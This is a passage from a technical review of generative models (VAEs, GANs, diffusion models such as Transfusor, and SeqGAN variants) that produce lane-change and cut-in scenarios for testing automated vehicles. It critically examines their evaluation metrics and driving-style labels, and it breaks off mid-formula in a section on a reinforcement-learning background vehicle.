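The VAE scored best and TimeGAN worst on both measures. The basic GAN and WGAN were almost level on MiVo, but WGAN was better on the Hungarian distance. All four models matched the recorded distribution of sideways positions, but only the VAE reproduced the whole distribution of speeds. WGAN missed some peaks, and the basic GAN and TimeGAN missed important ones. The team points out that these gaps distort a tested system's estimated failure rate if the missing cut-ins are unusually dangerous or unusually harmless.

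The WGAN covered more of the variety in the recorded cut-ins than the basic GAN did, as its loss should encourage, but its paths were the noisiest. The team judged that only the VAE's paths were smooth enough to use in a simulator without further processing.

These results make the VAE a sensible first choice, but the measures favour it. Its training minimises the squared distance to recordings, and both measures use the same kind of distance. They also penalise noise, which a simple filter might remove from the GANs' output. The team scored that output unfiltered, so filtering could change the ranking. The team also did not compare recordings with each other, so it is unclear how close 0.246 is to the best possible score.

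One term in TimeGAN's loss could also explain why its cut-ins lacked variety. TimeGAN uses an autoencoder and generates latent values, which this term pulls towards the latent values of recorded cut-ins. As written in the paper, the term compares each recording with output from unrelated random numbers, so a generator can minimise it by always producing the average. The team had also replaced TimeGAN's recurrent layers with convolutional ones, which slide small filters along the sequence, so the result may not apply to the original design.

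The models generate the sideways position and speed of the car cutting in, but not the tested vehicle's speed or the gap between the two vehicles, which is the most important omission for testing. A tester has to add both before calculating TTC or time headway. Demetriou and colleagues' models do generate the gap, but they output only relative positions, so a tester cannot tell from the output which vehicle changed speed.

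### One autoencoder for six manoeuvres

In *Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders* (Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle, 2025), the same team then trained a single VAE on 44,600 recorded manoeuvres of six types. These are cut-ins, cut-outs (a car leaves the test car's lane) and cut-throughs (a car crosses that lane), each to the left and to the right.

The encoder does not receive the type. An extra layer predicts it from the ten latent variables, and the loss penalizes wrong predictions, which encourages the encoder to keep different types apart. The layer adds only 66 parameters to the roughly 227,600 in the rest of the network.

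The single model took 23 minutes to train, compared with about 10 minutes for each of six separate models. It generated the six types about as often as they occur in the recordings, and its type predictions were almost always right. However, it reconstructed manoeuvres slightly less accurately than the separate models did. The paper also reports that the single model generates each manoeuvre about 40 times faster. Since the networks are nearly identical, most of that speedup probably comes from how the team ran them.

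When a reviewer asked about physically implausible output, such as abrupt acceleration, Mammen and colleagues replied that extreme manoeuvres absent from the real data would harm certification. This is reasonable when the aim is to estimate a failure rate, because invented dangerous manoeuvres would inflate it. The reply does not establish whether the model reproduces the extreme manoeuvres that are in the data.

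In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) checked recorded and generated manoeuvres against limits on acceleration, sideways speed and sideways jerk (how quickly sideways acceleration changes). Among cut-ins to the right, 14.1% of recordings exceeded the limit on speeding up or braking, compared with 10.2% of the VAE's output. The model thus produced over a quarter fewer of these abrupt cases, as one would expect from averaging. But among cut-ins to the left, the share with too much sideways jerk rose from 0.5% to 8.0%. Small errors in a generated path have a large effect on jerk, so a path can look smooth and still contain movements that few real drivers make.

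The VAE did worst on cut-throughs to the left. The share of these within all the limits fell from 84.3% in the recordings to 74.5% in the VAE's output. The paper attributes this drop partly to how few cut-throughs the training data contain. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because cut-throughs to the right are also uncommon, and the share of those within the limits rose slightly, from 76.7% to 78.5%. A deliberately simple GAN did far worse than the VAE, with 5 to 13% of its output within the limits, depending on the type of maneuver.

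### What a latent variable says about the driver

A latent variable does not necessarily measure driving style on a scale from cautious to aggressive. To find out what the latent variables contain, Mammen and colleagues tried to predict known properties of each manoeuvre from all ten of them, first with a linear formula and then with a small neural network. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each method explained.

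| Property | Linear formula | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Starting speed | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Average sideways speed | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Duration of the sideways movement | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The paper treats average sideways speed as a measure of aggressiveness, but much of the variation in that speed is simply direction, because it is positive for moves to the left and negative for moves to the right. The result of 0.81 is therefore less strong than it looks. The latent variable that best predicted sideways speed, with an R² of 0.58, was one that the team had reserved for the type of manoeuvre. The best single latent variable for duration, which is closer to what people mean by abruptness, explained only 2% of its variation.

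The VAE's compression is also not always better than a linear one. The team compared the VAE with principal component analysis, which, like de Gelder and colleagues' method, adds up fixed patterns. The best single latent variable explained 76% of the variation in starting position, compared with 68% for the best single pattern. For the change in speed during the manoeuvre, the best latent variable explained 50% and the best pattern 77%.

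Labels can give a latent variable a definite meaning. The team had introduced the reserved variable in Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*. Each type of manoeuvre has its own target value, and the loss includes the squared distance between the variable and that target. Another variable in the same model learned to follow speed without any label. Speed accounts for much of the difference between recordings, so storing it reduces the rebuilding error considerably. Differences in driving style have a smaller effect on the 300 numbers, and nothing in the loss makes the encoder store them in a single variable.

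*TAE* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to drivers, using an autoencoder with latent variables for aggressiveness and intention. The autoencoder learns these variables from partly labelled data and knowledge about traffic. Another option is a conditional autoencoder, which receives the label as an extra input. Dong and colleagues used one as a baseline for Transfusor. A designer can also make the decoder compute the path from a formula that includes the duration of the lane change, so that one latent variable has to represent that duration.

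The latent variable z describes a manoeuvre and not necessarily a driver. The test cars usually meet another driver only once, so the encoder cannot learn which features of a cut-in a driver would repeat. If a simulator draws a new z for every cut-in, a background vehicle may be abrupt once and gentle the next time, as if a different person were driving. A tester could keep part of z fixed for each vehicle, but would need repeated recordings of the same people to know which part.

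## Transfusor: a diffusion model with driving-style labels

Transfusor lets a tester choose a vehicle type, a direction and a level of aggressiveness, then turns random noise into a lane change of that class. A tester can't request an aggressive driver from an ordinary autoencoder, because nothing makes its latent variables separate driving style from speed or position. Dong and colleagues found that Transfusor reproduced far more of the variety in highD than a conditional autoencoder did. However, their measure of variety mostly compares speeds, and the lane changes they label aggressive are mostly those in slow traffic.

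### How a diffusion model works

Transfusor is a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models can produce high-quality images. Training adds noise to recorded examples until almost nothing of them is left, and teaches a neural network to undo the damage. Here an example, x₀, is a recorded lane change. Each step k shrinks its values slightly and adds random noise of variance βₖ. Many small normal errors add up to one larger normal error, so the program can jump straight to any step:

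xₖ = √ᾱₖ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, αₖ is 1 − βₖ, and ᾱₖ is the product of all the α values up to step k. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step √ᾱ is about 0.006, so the original values have shrunk to less than 1% of their size. Transfusor's published plots span 100 steps.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded lane change x₀ and a random step k.
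2. Draw the noise ε and calculate xₖ.
3. Give the network xₖ, the step number and the label c, and let it estimate the noise.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss, ‖ε − estimated noise‖².

Suppose √ᾱₖ is 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱₖ) is 0.6, one value in the recording is 0.5, and the noise drawn for it is −1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and its estimate implies an original value of (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425.

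To generate a lane change, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes a little of the estimated noise ε̂ and adds some fresh noise z:

xₖ₋₁ = (xₖ − βₖ ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₖ)) / √αₖ + √βₖ z

In the example, with βₖ = 0.02, the value moves from −0.2 to about −0.17, and the fresh noise then shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.14. The last step adds no noise.

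Transfusor's loss is a squared error, but generating each path in many steps keeps averaging from smoothing the output as it does in an autoencoder. When xₖ is very noisy, the network's best estimate is based on an average of many lane changes. Suppose half of the recorded cars move over early and half late. The first steps lead towards a blend of the two. Chance then leaves the partly formed path slightly closer to one of them, the next estimate moves further towards it, and the finished path is either early or late.

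A diffusion model is also less prone to mode collapse than a GAN. It trains on every recorded lane change, so a network that failed to learn how abrupt drivers change lanes would estimate the noise badly on those examples. Rare drivers still contribute little to the total loss, though, and the network has few examples of them to learn from.

### How a label steers generation

Transfusor's label is one of twelve classes, which combine car or lorry, left or right, and low, normal or high aggressiveness. The network stores a learned list of numbers for each class and joins it to a similar code for the step k. A special layer then merges this combined code c with the features x of the noisy path:

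output = (W₁x + b₁) × gate + (W₃c + b₃)

The gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the path's information passes through. Dong and colleagues say the label determines these values, but their printed formula calculates the gate from the path alone, so the label would affect only the shift at the end. Either way, the same noisy path gets a different noise estimate under a different label, and the differences add up over the steps.

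A stronger form of steering comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program replaces the label with a blank for a random share of the examples, so one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a label. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

If the estimate is 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, a weight w of 0 gives 0.5 and a weight of 1 gives 0.7. Larger weights produce examples that fit the label more clearly but vary less. In Ho and Salimans's illustration with three overlapping classes, a larger w moved the classes apart and concentrated each in a smaller region. For lane changes, that could exaggerate aggressive driving and remove the borderline cases. Dong and colleagues say they apply the same concept, but they give no value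 for w, and their equations contain only the estimate with the label.

### The recordings and the network

Dong and colleagues extracted 7,575 lane changes from highD. For each one, they kept the three seconds before and after the vehicle crossed the lane marking. They reduced these 150 frames to 15 points, one every 0.4 seconds, and trained the model on the movements from one point to the next. The program adds up the generated movements to get the path, so an error in an early movement shifts every later position.

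They also tried fitting the window to each lane change, starting and ending it where the sideways speed, averaged over one second, settles below 0.2 m/s. For the model, they used the fixed six-second window, though they acknowledge that a fixed window ignores differences in how long people take to change lanes.

The paper measures the aggressiveness of each lane change by dividing the vehicle's mean sideways speed by its mean forward speed. A lane change is highly aggressive (labelled "over") if this ratio is more than one standard deviation above the mean, low if it is more than one standard deviation below, and normal otherwise. This gives 531 highly aggressive lane changes (7%), 396 low (5%) and 6,648 normal.

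The network that estimates the noise is a transformer. For each point on the path, a transformer calculates weights for all the points and combines their information accordingly:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K are two learned transformations of the points, d is the length of each transformed point, and softmax makes the weights for each point add up to 1. The noise estimate for the end of a lane change can therefore depend directly on how it began. Transfusor has four such layers and 1.1 million adjustable parameters, compared with 1.9 million for the conditional autoencoder. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

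### Results by class

Dong and colleagues compare two paths by their average displacement error, which is the distance between the vehicles' positions at the same moment, averaged over the 15 points. Two paths match if this error is below a threshold of 0.5 or 1.0 metres. From the matches they calculate two coverage values:

- c1 is the share of recorded lane changes that at least one generated lane change matches.
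- c2 is the share of generated lane changes that match at least one recording.

A model that repeats one realistic path gets a high c2 but a low c1, while one that scatters paths across the road could get a high c1 but a low c2. Each table cell lists c1, then c2.

| Class | Recordings | Transfusor, 0.5 m | Autoencoder, 0.5 m | Transfusor, 1.0 m | Autoencoder, 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, left, low | 130 | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
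| Car, left, normal | 2,733 | 0.61 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 1.00 |
| Car, left, high | 188 | 0.06 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
| Car, right, low | 206 | 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Car, right, normal | 3,271 | 0.27 / 0.96 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Car, right, high | 268 | 0.14 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
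| Lorry, left, low | 2 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Lorry, left, normal | 384 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.21 / 1.00 |
| Lorry, left, high | 24 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.08 / 1.00 |
| Lorry, right, low | 58 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
| Lorry, right, normal | 260 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.22 / 1.00 |
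| Lorry, right, high | 51 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.25 / 1.00 |

At the 1.0-metre threshold, Transfusor reproduced 70% of the recordings and the autoencoder reproduced 7%, weighted by class size. At 0.5 metres, the figures were 43% and 2%. Nearly everything the autoencoder generated resembled one of the same few recordings. Dong and colleagues plotted its output and found that it had learned little more than one average path for each class.

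Autoencoders don't always fail this badly. Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle trained one on cut-ins with a very small weight on the divergence term in its loss, and it captured the variety of speeds in the recordings. Dong and colleagues don't report their weight, and too large a value could have caused the collapse. Their results show that Transfusor beat one particular autoencoder, but a better-tuned one might have come much closer.

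Transfusor did worst on cars labelled highly aggressive, which matter most to a tester if the labels mean what they seem to. At 1.0 metres it reproduced only 28% of their lane changes, compared with 72% for normal cars. Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results in rare classes to a lack of examples and suggest augmenting the data.

The class of lorries moving left with low aggressiveness contains just two recordings. At the 1.0-metre threshold, generated paths matched both recordings (c1 of 1.00), but 88% of the generated paths matched neither (c2 of 0.12). Two recordings are too few to tell whether those paths are plausible variations or wrong. The network also had little chance to learn from similar lane changes, because it treats each of the twelve combinations of vehicle type, direction and aggressiveness as a separate category. With a separate code for each attribute, it could have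 combined what it learned from the other 408 lorries moving left with what it learned from the other gentle drivers.

The c2 value for this class fell from 0.16 to 0.12 when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.0 metres, even though relaxing the threshold can only add matches. Unless there is an error in the table, the two thresholds must have had different sets of generated paths. All the c2 values are also multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 generated paths per class, but the paper doesn't give the number.

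The number of generated paths matters because c1 rises with every extra path. If each path has a 2% chance of matching a particular recording, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 paths will match it, and at least one of 500 almost certainly will. Without the number of paths, nobody can compare these c1 values with another model's.

### What counts as a match

Differences in forward speed account for most of the average displacement error. Two cars that start together and differ in speed by 0.33 m/s are 2 metres apart after six seconds, and 1 metre apart on average over that time. A generated path must therefore have almost exactly the right speed to count as a match at the looser threshold.

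This seems to explain the autoencoder's scores. Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars*, measured 8,420 lane changes in highD. The middle half of the cars drove at 26.5 to 33.1 m/s, and the middle half of the heavy vehicles at 24.1 to 25.9 m/s. If a single path in the middle of each range matched every vehicle within 0.33 m/s of it, it would cover about 5% of the cars and 19% of the heavy vehicles. These shares are close to the autoencoder's c1 in the normal classes, which was 0.05 to 0.07 for cars and 0.21 to 0.22 for lorries. Lorries' similar speeds probably make them easier for Transfusor too.

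The measure is much less sensitive to how a car moves sideways. Two cars with the same forward speed could cross the marking at the same moment and each move over by 3.75 metres, one in three seconds and the other in six. If both follow the fifth-degree polynomial used for MOBIL's lane changes, they are 0.29 metres apart on average over the six-second window, so they match even at the 0.5-metre threshold. A model could therefore replace every abrupt lane change with a gentle one at the right speed and still score well, although the tested vehicle would have much more warning.

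### What the aggressiveness label measures

The label has a similar weakness. Mean sideways speed is sideways distance divided by time, and every recording lasts six seconds. German motorway lanes are typically about 3.75 metres wide, so a car that completes its lane change within the recording averages 3.75 / 6 = 0.625 m/s sideways, however abruptly it moves. The other quantity in the ratio is forward speed.

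| Forward speed | Time taken to change lane | Peak sideways speed | Ratio over six seconds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | 3 s | 2.3 m/s | 0.018 | normal |
| 35 m/s | 6 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.018 | normal |
| 15 m/s | 3 s | 2.3 m/s | 0.042 | high |
| 15 m/s | 6 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.042 | high |

Dong and colleagues describe aggressive lane changes as rapid, abrupt and often made at high speed, sometimes cutting off other vehicles. But their ratio falls as forward speed rises, so the driver who darts across at 126 km/h counts as normal and the one who moves over calmly in slow traffic counts as highly aggressive. The ratio also does not include the gap to other vehicles.

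In the published statistics, the ratio for cars moving left has a mean of 0.0193 and a standard deviation of 0.0071, so anything above 0.0264 is labelled highly aggressive. A completed lane change exceeds this if the car's speed is below 0.625 / 0.0264 = 23.7 m/s. For cars moving right, the limit is 24.4 m/s, or 88 km/h. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, both limits would be about 1.5 m/s lower. A car at 35 m/s can still get the label, but only by moving about 5.4 metres sideways in six seconds, which is well over one lane width.

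Lane changes that don't fit into the window weaken this argument only slightly. In Li and colleagues' sample, half of the cars took between 4.7 and 6.5 seconds. If the car follows the polynomial, the middle six seconds of a nine-second lane change contain 93% of the sideways movement. Increasing the duration from three to nine seconds therefore lowers the ratio by only 7%, whereas slowing from 35 to 15 m/s more than doubles it.

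A car that completed its lane change would have to travel at about 50 m/s to get the "low" label, and the fastest car in Li and colleagues' sample reached 47.1 m/s. At their median car speed of 30.3 m/s, a car gets the label only if it moves less than about 2.3 metres sideways during the window. Some drivers with this label may have been gentle, taking much longer than six seconds to change lanes. Others may have started close to the marking or been near the edge of the drone's view. Krajewski and colleagues counted 5,600 lane changes that were complete in the drone's view, fewer than the 7,575 in Transfusor's training data, although the two teams may have defined completeness differently.

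The same arithmetic explains why only two lorries moving left got the low label. A few extreme values made the standard deviation of their ratios very large, so the limit for "low" is only 0.0112. To fall below it, a lorry would have to complete its lane change at more than 56 m/s (about 200 km/h), or move less than 1.7 metres sideways at a normal 25 m/s. These two recordings may show unfinished lane changes rather than unusually cautious drivers.

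Lorries have higher average ratios than cars, by 28% when moving left and 23% when moving right. Dong and colleagues suggest that lorries can be very aggressive when they move right, perhaps because a lane is blocked. A simpler explanation is that lorries are slower. In Li and colleagues' sample, the median car was 21% faster than the median heavy vehicle, which accounts for most of the difference. Multiplying each vehicle type's average ratios by its median speed gives almost the same sideways speed for both, about 0.58 m/s for cars and 0.59 to 0.62 m/s for lorries. By other measures, heavy vehicles were more cautious. They took about half a second longer to change lane and kept an average time headway of 2.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.5 seconds for cars.

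The adaptive window would have improved the label but not fixed it. The ratio would then be the sideways distance divided by the forward distance covered during the lane change, so it would partly reflect how abrupt the lane change was. But a car that takes six seconds to change lanes at 20 m/s would get the same value as one that takes three seconds at 40 m/s. A label based on peak sideways speed or acceleration, together with the gap left to the vehicle behind, would be closer to what people mean by aggressive.

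### What a tester would still have to supply

Transfusor generates a path for one vehicle on an empty road. It has no input for surrounding vehicles, so a tester has to place the path in traffic, where the vehicle follows it in open loop, without reacting to other vehicles.

The user can't set the speed either. To get a car that cuts in at 25 m/s, they have to generate paths until one has about the right speed. Asking for high aggressiveness will mostly produce slow cars. A slow car could still make a test harder if the tested vehicle is much faster, but in the recordings the vehicles around a slow car were probably slow too.

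Every generated lane change lasts six seconds. Abrupt lane changes fit within that time, with some straight driving before and after, but the simulator has to complete the slowest ones itself. It also has to fill in the positions between the 15 points. At 30 m/s, the car travels 12 metres between points, and small sideways movements within that distance are lost. A tested vehicle might rely on those movements as early signs of a cut-in.

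Dong and colleagues trained on all 7,575 lane changes and report no separate evaluation set. A program that replayed the recordings would therefore score 1.00 on both coverage values. De Gelder and colleagues guard against this with a penalty for staying too close to the training data. A c2 below 1.00 can mean that a model has gone beyond its recordings. Dong and colleagues consider some of this desirable, but an impossible path lowers c2 as much as a realistic new one.

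Transfusor also proposes taking paths from before the last denoising steps to get a wider range of test scenarios. These paths cover more of the road, but the extra variety comes from leftover noise, which makes the car's position jitter from point to point, rather than from unusual drivers.

### Later diffusion models with driving styles

Several diffusion models from 2025 and 2026 take both a driving style and the surrounding traffic as inputs. Most plan for the automated vehicle itself, to suit its passengers' tastes. In *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) give their network a style (aggressive, normal or conservative), a map, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of up to 100 other road users. The network plans five seconds ahead in 50 steps. While it removes noise, extra terms steer the path away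 from collisions and towards a suitable speed. The planner scored 91.76 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios and 80.32 on a harder set. A reduced version took about 93 milliseconds per plan on a computer designed for vehicles.

*Drive As You Like* (2025) also presents a planner with several styles. In nuPlan it replans every half second, so it can respond to changes in traffic, whereas a car following a Transfusor path is committed to it for six seconds. In principle, a simulator could use such a planner to control a background vehicle. Testers would first need to compare its driving with that of real people, because nuPlan's score rewards safe and comfortable progress, and many human cut-ins are neither safe nor comfortable.

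Such planners need examples of each style. In *D3-MoE*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created these examples for a planner that works from camera images. They treated each recorded drive as normal and made an aggressive version by raising the speed by 5 to 25%, within limits set by curves and traffic rules. For the conservative version, they reduced the speed and widened the gap to the vehicle ahead. Aggressive driving is therefore faster by definition in their data, whereas it is usually slower in Transfusor's.

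The invented examples affected how the planner drove. Its conservative style had more sideways acceleration than its normal style, because the artificial conservative drivers kept rigidly to the centre of the lane while real people cut corners. On a benchmark that combines safety, comfort and progress, the aggressive style scored 80.9, the conservative 85.5 and the normal 88.2. The styles clearly differ, but two of the three are based on the team's idea of a driver rather than on recorded drivers.

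In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) used recorded behaviour to label the driving style in nearly 30,000 short drives from Singapore and the United States. They first sorted the drives into eleven kinds of traffic situation, such as merging or turning at a junction, and set separate rules for each. For example, a sudden lane change that leaves little headway to the vehicle behind suggests an aggressive driver. Such a rule reflects the danger of a cut-in much better than a ratio of two speeds does. An AI model that interprets video also classified each drive, and people checked the difficult cases.

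Hao and colleagues labeled a drive aggressive if either the rules or the AI model indicated it, but conservative only if both did. The size of the aggressive group depends partly on this choice, so it can't be used to estimate how many drivers are aggressive. The labels also describe single short drives rather than lasting habits.

Some recent models do control the background traffic. *RADE* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) generates paths for all the vehicles at a roundabout together. It plans 3.2 seconds ahead, advances every vehicle by 0.4 seconds and then plans again, so the vehicles react to each other throughout the run. To keep the motion physically possible, it replaces each generated movement with the most similar of 1,024 movements taken from recordings.

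*RADE* has one risk setting for the whole scene instead of a style for each driver. This setting is based on post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. The risk value is 1 if the shortest such time is below 0.16 seconds and about 0.27 if it is one second. The model applies Ho and Salimans's guidance to this value. At a high setting, some vehicles enter the roundabout in front of others, but the user doesn't choose which ones, and no vehicle keeps a consistent driving style.

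Wang and colleagues compared the simulated traffic with recordings from a roundabout near Aachen. Distances between vehicles matched closely at every risk setting, and speeds slightly less well. As the setting rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of 30-second runs with a crash increased from 20.6% to 50.6%. The setting clearly changes risk as intended, but even the lowest crash rate is far too high for a real roundabout. Matching the distribution of distances was evidently not enough to reproduce rare events accurately. The experiments also didn't include an automated vehicle under test, which the team leaves to future work.

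Two other models come closer to what a motorway test needs. *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (2026) uses three seconds of movement by nine vehicles to predict one vehicle's next five seconds, given a label for moving left, moving right or staying in lane. It is a predictor, and its label specifies the manoeuvre but not the driving style. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) picks the background vehicle most likely to interact with the tested vehicle and controls it in closed loop. A tester guides this background vehicle's behaviour by setting objectives, without first having to define an aggressive driver.

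## Dangerous lane changes generated from a few hundred examples

Ordinary traffic contains few abrupt lane changes, so a model trained on it learns them badly, as Transfusor's results for its rare classes show. Two teams have therefore trained networks only on very short lane changes, with about 500 examples each. *Generalization Generation of Hazardous Lane-changing Scenarios for Automated Vehicle Testing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind accelerated evaluation) used NGSIM recordings. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used highD and added a background vehicle that learns to cause collisions. Both systems produce dangerous situations, but most of the danger comes from rules and rewards that the designers added rather than from the recorded drivers.

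### How SeqGAN builds a path

Both systems adapt *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a method for generating sequences such as poems and music. An ordinary GAN learns by making small changes to the numbers it generates, in the direction the discriminator's output indicates. This doesn't work for words, because a small change to one word doesn't usually produce another. A discriminator also scores only finished sequences, so its output doesn't show which step went wrong.

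SeqGAN treats generation as a series of decisions. For a lane change, the generator looks at the path so far, gives each candidate for the next point a probability and draws one. In both systems a point consists of a sideways position and a forward speed. The reward for a finished path is D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the path is a recording. To value a step in an unfinished path, the program lets the generator complete the path N times at random and averages the results:

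Q(step) = (1/N) × Σ D(completed path)

Suppose the generator has produced ten of a path's 20 points, and the car can next either keep moving sideways or straighten up. Four completions of the first option score 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, an average of 0.6, and four completions of the second average 0.3. Training adjusts the generator in the direction Q × ∇ ln G(step | path so far), where Q is the step's average score and G is the probability the generator gave it. Over many draws, this makes the first option more likely and the second less likely.

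Before this stage, the generator learns to predict the next point in each recording. If a network is trained only in this way, its own small errors can lead it into paths that no recording contains. Training with rewards also uses paths that the generator has produced itself.

SeqGAN's generator picks positions and speeds from a finite list of values, although both vary continuously in driving, so a path can jump from one point to the next.

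### 50,000 paths from 511 recordings

Zhao and colleagues started with 1,740 lane changes from one of the two NGSIM highways and kept the 511 that took less than 2 seconds. Their version of SeqGAN, BN-AM-SeqGAN, uses batch normalisation in the generator, which rescales its internal values to make training more stable. It also gives the discriminator attention layers, which weigh the points of a path against each other as a transformer does.

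The network generated 62,681 paths to get 50,000 usable ones, which took under 2 seconds and had no large jumps. About 80% were usable, compared with 71% from plain SeqGAN and 73% from RankGAN, another adversarial network. The table shows how long the usable lane changes took.

| Duration | Recorded | BN-AM-SeqGAN | SeqGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8–2.0 s | 53.1% | 54.1% | 53.1% |
| 1.6–1.8 s | 31.5% | 30.5% | 33.5% |
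| 1.4–1.6 s | 12.3% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| 1.2–1.4 s | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 1.0–1.2 s | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an error of 0.63, without a unit, for the distribution of durations. This is the root mean square difference between the recorded and generated percentages, so the unit is percentage points, not seconds. Plain SeqGAN's error is 1.04 points.

We can't infer much about human drivers in general from either figure. If someone recorded another 511 lane changes from the same population, chance alone would make their percentages differ from the first set by about 1.5 points. Both networks match their training data more closely than a second set of real lane changes probably would, and the difference between the networks is too small to matter. The generated speeds are also close to the recorded ones, with means of 12.4 and 12.2 m/s at the start of the lane change.

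### How the tested vehicle's position creates the danger

The time to collision between the tested vehicle and the car cutting in was below 1 second in 99.54% of the 50,000 scenarios. The network generates only the path of the car cutting in. A separate formula then sets the tested vehicle's speed and starting position.

Zhao and colleagues wanted situations in which a vehicle can only just avoid a collision. They assume that the tested vehicle brakes at up to 6 m/s² from the moment the other car begins to move over. The tested vehicle reaches the other car's speed just as the lane change ends, with its front bumper touching the other car's rear. The formula calculates the starting gap and speed by working backwards from that moment.

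This assumption fixes the TTC almost regardless of the path. If the closing speed falls steadily from Δv to zero over a lane change lasting t seconds, it averages Δv/2, so the starting gap must be Δv × t/2. Dividing that gap by Δv gives a starting TTC of t/2, so any lane change that takes less than 2 seconds starts with a TTC below 1 second. The paper also allows 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, which changes the result only slightly. A straight path that reached the next lane within 2 seconds would therefore produce a TTC this low just as well as one generated by BN-AM-SeqGAN.

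For a lane change of 1.8 seconds, the formula gives a closing speed of 10.2 m/s and a gap of 8.7 metres. If the car cutting in is going 12.4 m/s, the tested vehicle arrives at 22.6 m/s, or 81 km/h. The average speeds of the 511 recorded cars ranged from 1 to 23 m/s, so the tested vehicle is about as fast as the fastest of them. The recordings also show the vehicles actually behind these drivers, and so the gaps the drivers accepted. The formula does not use these gaps, although they are the part of the driver's decision that matters most to a vehicle behind.

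The team also loaded the scenarios into a simulator built with the Unity game engine. Both cars followed calculated trajectories, so the demonstration didn't test any driving software.

### A better score can mean less variety

Xiong and colleagues rebuilt both of SeqGAN's networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry information from one step to the next with relatively few parameters, and added an attention layer to the generator. They trained the resulting model, GA-SeqGAN, on 520 highD lane changes. The table shows what each modification contributed and how the networks performed with only 50 training examples. A lower loss is better.

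| Network | Training examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 520 | 11.24 |
| SeqGAN with GRUs | 520 | 10.37 |
| GA-SeqGAN (GRUs and attention) | 520 | 10.11 |
| SeqGAN | 50 | 13.14 |
| GA-SeqGAN | 50 | 11.45 |

The GRUs account for about three-quarters of the improvement on the full set. With 50 examples, the new design's advantage over SeqGAN is larger, and two older training methods did worse than SeqGAN, at 14.2 and 14.4. This is fair evidence that the new design works better with little data, at least by this measure.

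The loss is the average of −ln p over the generated lane changes, where p is the probability of each one in real traffic. Yu and colleagues could calculate p exactly in their main experiment because they had produced the "real" data with a known network. Nobody has an exact formula for human drivers, so p has to be estimated with a model fitted to the same few hundred recordings.

A generator also scores better on this measure if it leaves out rare behaviour. Suppose 90% of real lane changes are of one kind and 10% of another. A generator that produces both in the right proportions has a loss of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33, while one that never produces the rare kind has a better loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of loss to compare their networks, so neither team's losses can rule out mode collapse. A coverage measure like the one Dong and colleagues used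 would have been more informative.

### A background vehicle that learns to collide

The car cutting in runs in open loop in Zhao and colleagues' scenarios, whereas Xiong and colleagues' background vehicle runs in closed loop and is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Its observations include its own speed and direction and the vehicles around it.

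The learning algorithm, recurrent proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each round of training can change the vehicle's behaviour. It maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

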